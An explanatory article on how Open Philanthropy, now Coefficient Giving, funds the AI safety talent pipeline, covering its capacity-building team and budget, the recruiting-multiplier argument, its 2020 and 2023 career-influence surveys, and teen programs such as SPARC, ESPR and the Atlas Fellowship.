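# Open Philanthropy's funding of the AI safety talent pipeline: student groups, training programs and career changes

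## Open Philanthropy and the funding of a field's workforce

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaking organization that has funded much of the training, advice and early support that helps people start working on AI safety. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its grants in this area go to summer programs for teenagers, university student groups, career advisers, online courses, research fellowships and government placements, and some go directly to individuals who want to change careers. Together these programs form a talent pipeline, the series of steps a newcomer takes toward a job in the field.

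Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. They give through Good Ventures, the charitable foundation they started together. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective charities, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so for most of Open Philanthropy's history its main job was to find grants for the foundation. Open Philanthropy's communications director describes this arrangement as "outsourced staff" in Coefficient Giving's *The story behind our new name*. Other donors have since joined, but they provided at most a little over a fifth of the more than $1 billion the organization directed in 2025, based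 on figures in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had changed its name because of this growing group of donors. The old name had also led some journalists who met with staff to think the organization was part of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

AI safety work aims to make AI systems less dangerous, whereas capabilities work makes them more powerful. Technical safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study the computations inside them, and look for training methods that keep a system doing what people intend. People who work on AI safety policy, in governments, companies and think tanks, write rules for the most powerful systems and try to get them adopted. Much of the worry behind both kinds of work is about very large-scale harm, such as humans losing control of AI systems more capable than themselves.

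When Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety work in 2015, the field was very small. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, recalls in the Coefficient Giving letter that hardly any philanthropists then took the risks from rapid AI progress seriously, and that a shortage of talent and strategic clarity held back the early grantmaking. The two shortages made each other worse, because beginners need supervisors, employers and some idea of which problems are worth a career, and a field with few members can't offer much of any of these. So the early grants went mainly to talent pipelines and young research centers. A rough count of staff at AI safety organizations gives about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. The real numbers are probably higher, because the count leaves out many academics who do safety research without the label.

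### The team and its names

One team at Coefficient Giving works only on capacity building, or field-building, which means increasing the number or skill of the people who work on a problem instead of working on the problem directly. In an early hiring post, Open Philanthropy described this as work "at one level of indirection".

The team grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Effective altruists disagree about which causes those are, and they put money and careers into global health and animal welfare as well as AI. Many of those who chose AI did so because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists consider an event that ends or permanently damages civilization far worse than the deaths it causes at the time, because it also removes everything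 that might have come after.

The team's name once included both ideas. It appeared on Open Philanthropy's website as Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism), and its leader at the time, Claire Zabel, used a different name in the title of *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022). She wrote that the team aimed to grow and support the pool of people with the motivation and the position to work on longtermist priority projects. Its money came from the organization's "longtermist budget". By the hiring round of Open Philanthropy (2023), the team had become Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, and Open Philanthropy told applicants that the larger division had also been renamed, from Longtermism to Global Catastrophic Risks. Global catastrophic risks are events that could kill or disempower a large part of humanity, such as an engineered pandemic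 or a loss of control over AI.

The change of name widened the remit, at least on paper. People who wanted to prevent a pandemic or an AI disaster within their own lifetimes, without any theory about the far future, now plainly counted as successes. By spring 2025, Open Philanthropy's stated aim in *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* was to increase the number of people trying to prevent catastrophes, with a special focus on AI and biosecurity. The team was looking for future "partners, critics, and grantees", and it is a little unusual for a funder to seek critics.

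It is harder to say how far the team's practice moved. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, is still among its biggest grantees. Two Coefficient Giving funds now pay for the team's work, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities, and the second fund's page still lists strengthening the effective altruism movement among the things it supports. The split dates from 2025, when Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving and turned every program into a fund that outside donors could join. Coefficient Giving told effective altruists at the time that the team's members, structure and work had not changed. The team's subject has shifted more. Asya Bergal, a member since 2021, wrote in 2026 that the team now focuses mostly on AI.

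Nick Beckstead looked after the area alongside other duties until Zabel took it over in early 2019. The team had four people by early 2022. Open Philanthropy listed eight in spring 2025, and Asya Bergal counted eleven in 2026, a third of all the staff who make AI grants at Coefficient Giving. Zabel ran the team until 2024 and now leads a group that prepares for the possibility that very powerful AI arrives soon, according to her Coefficient Giving staff profile, *Claire Zabel*. Eli Rose directs the capacity-building program.

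### What it spends, and on whom

The eleven gave away more than $150 million in 2025, close to the $157 million that the technical AI safety team gave. Coefficient Giving was therefore spending about as much on the supply of people as on grants for technical research. With the field counted at about 1,100 workers, the spending comes to more than $130,000 per worker. The comparison is crude, because part of the money goes to biosecurity and to work that cuts across several risks, and because the count of workers is too low. Still, few professions can have had such a large recruiting and training budget for their size.

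It is also more than $13 million for each member of the team. When Coefficient Giving (2026) advertised for more grantmakers, for this team and four others, it said its biggest bottleneck was people, not funding.

Asked by a colleague in the field what the team paid for, Asya Bergal named these as the biggest grantees:

- MATS, which places newcomers with established researchers for a period of mentored research
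- the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)
- Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, California, that houses several safety organizations and runs fellowships
- BlueDot Impact, which teaches online courses
- LISA, a shared office for safety researchers in London
- Tarbell, which supports journalists who cover AI
- 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice
- the events that the research organization FAR.AI puts on
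- a large number of university groups

The budget rose sharply in 2021 and 2022. Claire Zabel reported commitments of about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020, $60 million in 2021, and more than $65 million in the opening months of 2022. She expected to double the figure several more times if she could hire enough good grantmakers. She attributed the growth partly to more money becoming available for longtermist projects, and partly to the team no longer agonizing over each grant. The team's research suggested that earlier grantees were bringing in promising people at a reasonable rate, and a funder learns much less from its fifth evaluation of an organization than from its first. So the staff spent less time judging proposals and more time creating programs people could apply to, such as scholarships and grants for developing university courses.

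This reflected a change in what they were trying to save, as Zabel had come to think that committed people's time was scarcer than money. A grant to 80,000 Hours pays for advisers, who spend time on every conversation, while a scholarship takes almost nobody's time. She thought the scholarship probably did less good per dollar but more per hour of skilled labor, and in 2022 she was willing to accept that tradeoff.

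The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) estimated that funding for "EA meta" work rose from $109 million in 2021 to $193 million in 2022, then fell to $117 million in 2023. Meta work helps indirectly, by developing talent, raising donations or working out which causes deserve priority. Open Philanthropy gave $299 million over the three years, about 70 percent of the total, and changes in its spending accounted for most of the rise and fall. Its capacity-building grants for catastrophic risks tripled in 2022, then dropped to twice the 2021 level.

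These totals leave out money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable arm made large grants to similar projects until the company collapsed in November 2022. CEARCH excluded those grants because the bankruptcy estate was demanding much of the money back, which made them more like loans. Student groups and fellowships therefore experienced a larger rise and fall in funding than the figures show.

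CEARCH's series also doesn't match Zabel's figures. If funding had started at her $60 million in 2021 and doubled by 2023, it would have reached $120 million, more than CEARCH's total for all funders that year. Presumably she counted commitments when the team made them, and CEARCH counted grants on some other basis. The trend over time is more reliable than the figure for any single year.

Zabel warned against reading much into the amounts. Even among grants that met the team's standard for funding, she thought the best tenth did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. If she is right, doubling the budget could double the effect or barely increase it, depending on where the new money went.

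CEARCH recorded growing criticism of Open Philanthropy, which does 70 percent of the spending in this market, including the complaint that its dominance distorted the community and made it less accountable. Some critics thought its spending on community building achieved little, or even sped up the dangers it was meant to reduce.

### The stages of the pipeline

A funder that wants more people in a field has several distinct things to do, and Open Philanthropy has paid for work on all of them. In rough order of a newcomer's age and experience they are:

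1. Reach the young, through summer programs and fellowships for gifted teenagers.
2. Support student groups at universities, and pay some of the people who organize them.
3. Advise students and professionals on which careers would do the most good.
4. Teach the basics, in online courses and engineering bootcamps.
5. Mentor beginners through a first piece of research under an established researcher.
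6. Pay individuals to study, take an unpaid internship or explore before they change careers.
7. Place people with technical knowledge in government.
8. Measure whether any of this changed what people went on to do.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy advertised for a grantmaker on its AI governance team who might specialize in talent pipelines for policy jobs, so the capacity-building team was not the only team recruiting for the field.

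People also don't move through the stages in a fixed order, and some skip most of them. Catherine, one of the people whose careers Asya Bergal describes, found 80,000 Hours' career advice through an internet search before starting university. At Oxford, Catherine joined the effective altruism group, made friends who cared about AI safety and argued with them about it. An acquaintance in the group suggested a summer research fellowship, which decided Catherine's move toward research. Catherine then did a second fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI and applied to Open Philanthropy on graduating.

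The last task is the hardest because it depends on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. If a student would have taken the same master's degree on a university scholarship, a grant that pays for the degree has almost no counterfactual impact, however good the student's later work. Coefficient Giving considers counterfactual impact when it funds individuals. Under the rules in its *Career development and transition funding*, staff may turn down a promising applicant who has equivalent support elsewhere.

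Often the programs get people into the field sooner than they would have entered it otherwise. Asya Bergal quotes a grantmaker who credits a career grant and a fellowship with a much faster start in AI governance, but who thinks they would probably have ended up there anyway. In that case the programs added some years of work, and a funder who counted the entire career as a success would be overstating their effect.

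Several programs can also claim credit for the same person's career. If all four steps were necessary for Catherine to work in AI governance, each has the full counterfactual impact of one career, and a funder who added up the four programs' results would count four careers instead of one. If any one of the steps would have been enough, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, because removing it alone would change nothing, even though she would not have entered the field without at least one of them.

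## Deciding that people were worth funding: the multiplier argument and two career surveys

A funder needs some reason to think that programs change careers at all before it can divide up the credit for a career like Catherine's. Open Philanthropy had a short argument about recruiting and two long surveys of people in or near the field. The argument is simple but fairly easy to rebut, so the case depends mostly on the surveys.

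### The multiplier argument

Asya Bergal gives the simplest form of the argument in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Someone who could spend a little time on direct work, such as safety research, would probably achieve more by using that time to get an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of the friend's life. If both have 40 working years left and the recruiting takes one year, the pair will do 79 years of direct work, instead of the 40 that the first person would have done alone. Bergal therefore claims that recruiting almost doubles a person's lifetime impact.

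She says the argument depends on how good the recruiter's own direct work would have been and how easily anyone can persuade people of similar talent. She has evidence for the second but relies mostly on intuition for the first, and she says she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work.

The recruiting must also change what people would otherwise have done. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a researcher who produces 10 units of useful work a year takes one year off to run a program, and the program moves one person into the field.

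| Who the program moves | Units gained | Units lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone equally able, who stays 20 years | 200 | 10 | +190 |
| Someone half as able, who stays 20 years | 100 | 10 | +90 |
| Someone half as able, who would have entered anyway two years later | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The same late entrant, but the researcher produces 20 units a year | 10 | 20 | −10 |

A program that adds a twenty-year career is still worthwhile if the recruit has half the researcher's ability. If the program only brings the career forward by two years, there is no gain, and there is a loss if the researcher was unusually good. Catherine guesses that the people at Oxford who cared about AI safety made a difference of perhaps six months, though those months led to the first fellowship.

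The numbers also depend on each extra person adding extra work. If a recruit takes a job that another good applicant would have filled, the field gains only the difference between what the two would accomplish. Zabel wrote in 2022 that effective altruist organizations still had many more applicants than jobs, even though they competed hard for the most promising applicants. But by the same reasoning, the field loses less research when a researcher leaves to run a program, because someone else can take the researcher's old job.

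That helps explain why Bergal is writing to marginal hires, the people whom organizations such as Apollo Research, METR and Anthropic's safety teams only just decide to take on. She thinks many of them could found a capacity-building organization or join one early, and would do more good there. When she asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research nonprofit Redwood Research, for his reaction, he didn't know how many of these people had the ability but thought that any who did should seriously consider it. Although he had chosen research over capacity building himself, he also called MATS at the very least competitive with Redwood as a way of getting safety research done.

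Bergal made a similar choice. In 2021 she divided her time at Open Philanthropy between technical safety grants and capacity building, then moved to capacity building full-time because she thought that team was several times more impactful, maybe ten times. She now thinks the opportunities in technical safety are much better than they were in 2021. So the first premise can change within a few years, and the argument may not hold in 2026 even if it did in 2021.

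Direct work and recruiting are also harder to separate than the argument suggests. Zabel came to think that good direct work can recruit people as effectively as programs designed to do so. A new insight can open up smaller questions for newcomers to work on, and a new organization needs staff. Seeing talented people make progress also makes the work look possible. A researcher who switches to recruiting therefore loses some recruits that their research would have attracted. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees with Bergal that the field does too little capacity building, but would like more of it to come from people who continue doing research.

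The multiplier also applies to harm. Bergal accepts that recruiters can misrepresent the ideas to large audiences, alienate people who would have been sympathetic, or give power to someone who makes the field worse. Her example of a substantial negative is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Some critics add that recruits may speed up AI. Bergal's best guess is that the good has substantially outweighed the bad overall, but she doesn't argue for this in detail.

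### If there is little time left

Counting twenty years of work from a twenty-year career assumes that human work will stay useful for that long. One reader of Bergal's post on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write, expected AI to outperform the top human experts by 2028. The reader thought that perhaps half of the people who started on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and so would already be moving effort away from the earliest stages of recruitment.

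Bergal replies that the objection has some force against programs for high school students. But she has often seen other people do useful work less than a year after getting involved, including some still at university, so most capacity building would look good even on very short timelines.

Bergal measures the delay from the point where someone is already engaged. In the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy found that about two to four years passed between people first hearing of effective altruism or related ideas and becoming involved enough for its advisers to notice them. Her reply is therefore more convincing for a research fellowship for people who have already made up their minds than for a student group's introductory meeting, which faces the longer delay.

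It also describes how quickly newcomers became useful in the past, which can't settle an objection about the future. The objection is that the amount a beginner must know before adding anything to what AI systems can do by themselves may rise faster than the beginner can learn. Another reader answered differently, arguing that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research anyway, and that most of it comes from helping other people understand what is happening with AI and what is at stake. The first reader conceded that the objection applies much less to policy and communications.

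Short timelines can even be a reason to recruit now. A third reader expected much more money for AI safety soon, partly from donors at Anthropic, and thought the field would then be short of good people and projects. Programs take time to set up, so a funder that waits for the money to arrive will start too late.

All sides assume that a program can change what somebody does for a living. Bergal believes this mainly because of what people in the field reported when her team asked them, though she admits that one might expect careers to be too random and chaotic for a program to change.

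### The 2020 survey

The first survey, which Zabel managed, ran from September to November 2020. Eli Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that it was meant to find out which community-building efforts had drawn people into longtermist work and helped them do more good there, so that Open Philanthropy could make better grants. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and 217 answered, a response rate of about 90 percent. Each respondent got $200 to keep or give to charity. Open Philanthropy told invitees the survey would take two hours, but Rose guesses it took about three.

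To find these people, the team consulted advisers with many contacts in fields such as technical AI safety, biosecurity and community building. It asked them to recommend people whose careers had high expected value, meaning that they seemed likely to do a great deal of good. As a rough guide, an adviser should be willing to spend at least a few hours a year helping each person they recommended. The adviser should also be willing to give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization if that were the only way to stop magic from blocking the person from ever working in the field.

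The team also wanted people whose promise had become apparent since mid-2017, so that the answers would reflect recent programs. This only partly worked, since respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015 on average, and Rose thinks most of the effects in the data happened between 2015 and 2018.

Some of the advisers worked at organizations that the survey asked about, and leaders of several of these organizations commented on its design. This could unintentionally distort the results. For example, an adviser who works at a workshop program knows its former participants, so those people get onto the list and then report that the workshop mattered to them.

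#### Weighting people by their careers

The team thought helping someone with a very valuable career mattered more than helping someone with a less valuable one. So it gave each respondent a weight, its best guess at the altruistic value of that person's career from a longtermist perspective. Two people with a weight of X were meant to represent as much value together as one person with a weight of 2X. One adviser rated all 217 respondents using their career plans, basic résumés and other advisers' comments. The other advisers then gave their own numbers where they disagreed, and the team averaged the results.

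Suppose Ana has a weight of 20 and Ben has a weight of 80. Ana says a student group helped her most, and Ben says a book did. If each person counts once, the group and the book each get half the credit. With the weights, the book gets 80 percent, because Ben's career counts four times as much as Ana's.

OpenAI did very well in the weighted results and much less well in the unweighted ones. Its employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased their positive impact. At the time, the group that founded Anthropic had not yet left the company. A funder who thinks OpenAI has made the world more dangerous would give some of those people a negative weight, which would change the ranking.

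Rose acknowledged how uncertain the weights were and wrote that ranking careers this way "felt weird and risky to do". People who had been around longer generally got higher weights because they had had more time to do something impressive. As a check, the team left out roughly the bottom 30 percent, the people it knew least about, and its main results hardly changed.

#### Who got the credit

The survey covered influences in two ways. It began with open questions, in which respondents named the four factors that had most increased their expected positive impact, whether or not these were related to effective altruism. According to Open Philanthropy, respondents gave 867 answers, including "my mom" and a generally altruistic mindset. Somewhat under half were clearly related to effective altruism and the communities around it.

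Respondents then rated a list of 34 organizations, authors, groups and websites by how much each had helped or hindered them. The team converted these ratings into "impact points", giving 1 point if something had helped slightly, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, with the same numbers as negatives for hindrance.

Among the 34, organizations got 60 to 70 percent of the credit, written works 20 to 30 percent, and groups and discussion sites 10 to 20 percent. Only one measure also covered conversations and other direct contact with particular people, and on that measure those people got about 30 percent, more than all the books and blogs together. Some individuals mattered as much as entire organizations, just by giving advice and making introductions. The influences that scored well most consistently were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, effective altruism groups,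 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer.

The rankings depended a good deal on whether the survey listed possible influences or asked respondents to name their own. Open Philanthropy came first or second when it was listed, but 13th or 15th in the unaided answers. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore the higher ranking, since respondents knew who was asking and may have been crediting Open Philanthropy for the programs it funded. Effective altruism groups came first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, in the unaided answers, but fourth or seventh when listed. The unaided answers deserve more trust here, because people shown a list of names are more likely to say which organizations they like.

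Before the survey, the team thought it plausible that a few efforts had helped these people more than a hundred times as much as the rest. The results looked much more even. The highest-scoring influence got about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none got more than 10 percent of the total. If that's right, a funder does better to support many kinds of program than to search for a single outstanding one.

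But some of the flatness comes from the questionnaire. A respondent could give one influence at most ten times as many points as another that had helped, and the other measures counted every answer equally. Someone whose career depended on one workshop couldn't report that it mattered a hundred times more than a pleasant podcast. The list of 34 also consisted of things the team already expected to matter, and it left out most of the minor projects that would have scored lowest. The results don't account for what each influence cost, so a funder can't use them to work out where the next dollar would do the most good.

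#### Four universities

The respondents were unusual even among effective altruists. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 61 percent had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities and 39 percent had a doctorate or were working on one. Forty-four percent had attended a top-15 university as undergraduates, compared with about 15 percent in a much larger open survey of effective altruists the year before.

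In all, respondents mentioned 66 different groups. Rose gives the share of all the impact points for groups that went to different kinds:

| Groups | Unweighted share | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at top-15 universities | 56% | 61% |
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

Open Philanthropy summarized these results as 65 to 75 percent for university groups and 40 to 55 percent for the four universities. Rose thought that places like Princeton and MIT, whose groups had received little credit, might have room for much more, though the results don't necessarily mean that a funder should put its money into groups at famous universities.

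Other explanations for the concentration are possible. The groups at the four universities were older than many of the others and had had more time to produce successful members. Oxford had a research institute in the field, the Future of Humanity Institute, as well as a student group. Advisers with many contacts are also more likely to know graduates of the places where the movement is already strong, and a promising student whom none of the advisers had met could not appear in the data.

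A fair number of the people who credited a group had also founded or organized it, and some said that running the group had deepened their involvement. They benefited from the responsibility, so an ordinary member who attended talks might have benefited much less.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, an open survey from the same year, provides a partial check. It asked effective altruists in general what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact. The most common answers were personal contact with other effective altruists, the 80,000 Hours website, GiveWell and local groups. Apart from GiveWell, which matters more to people who care about global health, these are close to the answers Open Philanthropy's hand-picked respondents gave. This similarity makes it less likely that Open Philanthropy got its answers just because it was the one asking. Both surveys still rely on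 people's own accounts of what influenced them.

The results influenced Open Philanthropy's decisions, as Zabel's greater confidence in its earlier grants shows. By 2023 the question had shifted from whether to fund recruitment to what kind of recruitment to fund. In March that year Alexander Berger invited seven people from Open Philanthropy and the organizations around it to discuss how much outreach should focus on particular causes. Bastian Stern's *Update on cause area focus working group* (2023) records that seven of the group's eight members thought Open Philanthropy should fund promising AI safety community-building projects generously, partly to learn from the results, and that the eighth was neutral. Three of the eight worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism or 80,000 Hours, so this wasn't an outside review.

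### The 2023 survey

The team ran a similar survey in 2023, with 329 respondents. They included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and capacity-building organizations, and people early in their careers who seemed promising. They again named their top four influences without a list to choose from. Sixty percent named at least one program or organization that the capacity-building team was funding. Some of the individual results, from Bergal's post:

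| Influence | Respondents naming it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| The Atlas Fellowship, for teenagers | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

The 25 percent for university groups in 2023 does not show a rise from 2020, when all effective altruism groups together got less than 10 percent of the impact points, because the two figures measure different things. The 2023 figure is the share of people who named university groups among up to four influences, so the percentages for all influences can add up to 400. The 2020 figure is a share of total credit, so the percentages can only add up to 100. If all 329 people gave four answers in 2023, there were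 1,316 answers, and the 82 for university groups make up about 6 percent of them. A group can be among the top four influences for a quarter of the field and still deserve a small share of the total credit. The 65 to 75 percent for university groups in 2020 is their share of the credit that went to groups of any kind.

Bergal is careful with the 60 percent figure, the survey's most impressive number. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do capacity building, and people found through a program's contacts are more likely than others in the field to say the program helped them. Respondents also knew that a funder of these programs was running the survey, which may have brought the programs to mind. The team tries to correct for some of this in its own use of the data. The survey is good evidence that funded programs mattered to many people who now do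 this work, but weak evidence about what fraction of the field those people make up.

MATS and the online course came at the bottom of the table, but the survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, when both were new, so their ranking doesn't mean that they had failed. Yudkowsky's essays, by contrast, had been attracting readers for well over a decade. MATS usually takes people who already know about AI safety, so its results should appear sooner than a student group's, but its fellows still had to finish the program, find work and become known to whoever drew up the survey invitations. If Open Philanthropy had moved money from MATS to university groups because of these counts, it would have penalized MATS for being new.

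### How nine people got in

Bergal couldn't share what survey respondents had written, so she asked people whose work she considers impactful how they came to do it. She published nine accounts and acknowledges that she selected them to some extent. They show how programs have worked in particular cases, but can't be used to estimate how often programs work.

Chance and personal contact come up often. Max Nadeau, who now makes technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving, went to a small workshop near San Francisco in 2022 and met someone who offered him a job as a teaching assistant at Redwood's machine learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He had planned to stay three days but stayed six weeks. The job led to an internship, during which he met the person who later hired him. Adam Kaufman of Redwood thinks he probably owes his job to a conversation with Shlegeris in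 a hot tub at a student retreat.

Often the effect was to make an interest in AI safety feel like a realistic career option. Neel Nanda, who does safety research at Google DeepMind, had known about the ideas since he was 14 but expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours in his second year at Cambridge convinced him that he was being too perfectionist about the choice. The adviser also put him in touch with people working on AI safety, some of whom he already knew but had never thought to ask about it. He later nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but spent a year on safety internships instead. It mattered to Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, that older students in Harvard's AI safety group had noticed him and kept reminding him to apply for things.

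Marius Hobbhahn's account is the best case for the multiplier. Someone gave him Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. In 2022 he began safety research on the side with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which he says removed his worries about whether this was financially responsible. He took part in MATS in early 2023, where he worked out a research agenda and found his first colleagues. He then founded Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people. He says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". In a survey that counts people, he would have been one more response crediting MATS, even though Apollo now employs a whole team.

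He also took seven years to get from the book to his first research grant. He spent many of those years studying to prepare, which probably made him better at the work. Still, his case fits the two-to-four-year delay in the 2020 data, or a longer one, much better than the turnaround of under a year that Bergal sees in many people.

Three of the nine came through Harvard, which again fits the 2020 results. But Ryan Kidd, who now runs MATS, co-organized a group at the University of Queensland during his physics doctorate. He ranks that group first among the things that got him into the field, and a funder that looked only at top-ranked universities would not have paid for it. In 2022 he traveled from Australia to California for a workshop, where he met funders, leading researchers and many of his future colleagues.

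### People who don't appear in the surveys

Rose called the 2020 survey "primarily data about success stories", and the same is true of the 2023 survey and of Bergal's nine accounts. All three cover people who ended up doing promising work and record what helped them. They leave out students who went to the same meetings and chose another career, so they can't show how often attending leads to such work. If 10 respondents credit a group, the survey would look the same whether 40 people had ever attended it, which would be an excellent record, or 4,000 had, which might be a poor one.

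They also leave out people whom the programs put off. Someone who found a student group pushy and never came back wouldn't have been on an adviser's list. The survey did pick up some milder dislike among people who had stayed. For all but a few of the 34 influences, less than 10 percent of the impact points were negative, but organizations and writings connected with the rationalist community, the circle that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, tended to draw more negative reactions. One influence outside that circle, which Open Philanthropy didn't name, did far worse. Among respondents who felt either positively or negatively about it, positive feelings made up only 17 percent by weight.

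Memory is another source of error. In a later part of the same series, on what respondents thought would have been the best age to encounter these ideas, Open Philanthropy warned that people may remember their younger selves as closer to their present beliefs than they were. In a survey of influences, faulty memory could lead people to give a program too little credit if they believe they were always going to care about AI, or too much if they like to say that a single conversation changed everything. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that, within the same three-hour questionnaire, about a fifth had put one organization, work or group among their top factors in the open questions and then preferred a different one when choosing from the list.

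## Finding gifted teenagers: SPARC, ESPR and the Atlas Fellowship

The earliest stage of the pipeline comes before university. Open Philanthropy's funding at this stage has gone mainly to three summer programs for gifted teenagers: SPARC in the United States, ESPR in Europe, and the Atlas Fellowship, which ran for two years and gave its students large scholarships.

Teenagers are about to choose a subject and a university, so an idea can still change what they study. Math and science competitions also make many of the most able students easy to find. The founders of Atlas gave another reason in *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022). They thought talented students were spending their free time trying to impress college admissions officers when they could be starting on problems that matter.

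Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of people in longtermist work gives this some support. The median respondent had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20, and 27 percent had heard by 18. Only 9 percent had heard by 16, according to Rose. Yet respondents' average answer for the best age to have heard was 16. Many wished they had known before they picked a degree, and some would have liked to finish their soul-searching before university.

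This is weak evidence for recruiting 16-year-olds. The survey left out anyone who encountered the ideas at 16 and was put off for good, and respondents may misremember what they were like at that age. Only five people wished they had heard about the ideas later, but three of them had first heard by 18, about 6 percent of those who heard that early. Open Philanthropy took faulty memory into account and still counted the answers as a point in favor of high school outreach.

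Even if the respondents are right about themselves, most of them found the ideas at university without having had any help at 16. A summer program would introduce people like them to the ideas about four years earlier, and they would spend most of that time studying. The benefit would have to come from choosing a better degree, or from reaching people who would otherwise never have heard of them.

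### SPARC and ESPR

SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, is a free camp of about ten days for roughly 30 students who are very good at math and science. SPARC says it has run every year since 2012. Its organizers in 2016 included Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who were then graduate students and are now well-known AI safety researchers. Another was Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. All the organizers except Salamon were unpaid. Yan Zhang, a mathematics professor at San Jose State University who was also an organizer in 2016, now directs the camp.

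The classes include estimation, causal inference, statistics and topology. A former Jane Street trader teaches a class on markets, and people who have worked at MATS and BlueDot teach AI safety. Students also run their own projects, and one group built a zip line to carry food between two buildings.

AI risk was more prominent in what the organizers told funders than it is in this list of classes. In a 2015 proposal to the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on AI risk, they described a camp that would emphasize AI and choosing a high-impact career, "including AI safety research as a primary consideration". Open Philanthropy had similar hopes. Its *Center for Applied Rationality* (2016), which explains its first grant to SPARC, expresses special interest in making students more aware of effective altruism and the risks from advanced AI. By August 2022, Good Ventures' *Center for Applied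 Rationality* expressed the hope that students would take up ideas related to effective altruism and longtermism.

That first grant, in May 2016, provided $304,000 over two years to a program that had spent about $90,000 in 2015. Part of it paid half the salary of a logistics manager, so that Christiano, Steinhardt and the others could spend more time on their other work. Open Philanthropy's main reservation was that the new employee would be managed by CFAR, whose management it had doubts about. Open Philanthropy gave the program another $560,000 in January 2018 and $700,000 in August 2022. The last grant, $180,000 in August 2024, was an "exit grant", according to Good Ventures' *SPARC*.

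SPARC now costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year, or roughly $3,300 to $5,000 per student. Quantitative trading firms have contributed $120,000, but the organizers would prefer not to depend on them alone. These firms want to hire the same mathematically gifted people as AI safety organizations. Neel Nanda, for example, nearly joined Jane Street instead of going into AI safety.

ESPR, the European Summer Program on Rationality, began as a version of SPARC. According to its *Center for Applied Rationality*, Open Philanthropy paid $120,000 for an eight-day pilot as part of a larger grant to CFAR, which was particularly interested in the talent pipeline for AI risk. In May 2017 Open Philanthropy added $340,000 over two years for a two-week workshop for about 40 mathematically gifted students aged 16 to 19. It expected the workshop to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact".

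ESPR then became independent of CFAR, and Open Philanthropy gave it $510,000 over two years. A later grant of $4,715,000, more than two and a half times what SPARC received in eight years, came with an increase in the upper age limit to 20. Open Philanthropy said ESPR would also use this money for a London residency program for its alumni.

### The Atlas Fellowship

Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and Sydney Von Arx started the Atlas Fellowship in 2022. In *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, they offered $50,000 each to about 100 high school students from anywhere in the world, along with a free summer program. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million in March 2022 through the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Future Fund, FTX's charitable arm, gave another $5 million, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*.

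Fellows could spend the scholarship on tuition, travel, equipment, tutoring or an unpaid internship. Once they turned 18, they could take it as a lump sum. Atlas also offered smaller awards to students in India and to 500 finalists, and set up a $1 million fund for fellows' projects. It paid $500 to anyone who nominated a student it accepted. One reader worried that this would encourage glowing references for weak candidates, and Atlas replied that nominations played no part in admissions.

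The Atlas Fellowship's application relied more on logic puzzles than on the kind of writing a college essay requires. One question in 2023 was roughly this: Brett has a certain gene and is analyzing Carmen's genes, while Carmen is analyzing the genes of Darius, who doesn't have it. Nobody knows whether Carmen has it. Is anyone with the gene analyzing someone without it? The answer is yes, because if Carmen has the gene she is analyzing Darius, and if she doesn't, Brett is analyzing her. Later stages took two to five hours of writing and at least one video interview. The program's description of the people it wanted, which appears below its *November 2023 Update* (2023), lists intellectual ability, initiative, curiosity and a liking for evidence against their own opinions.

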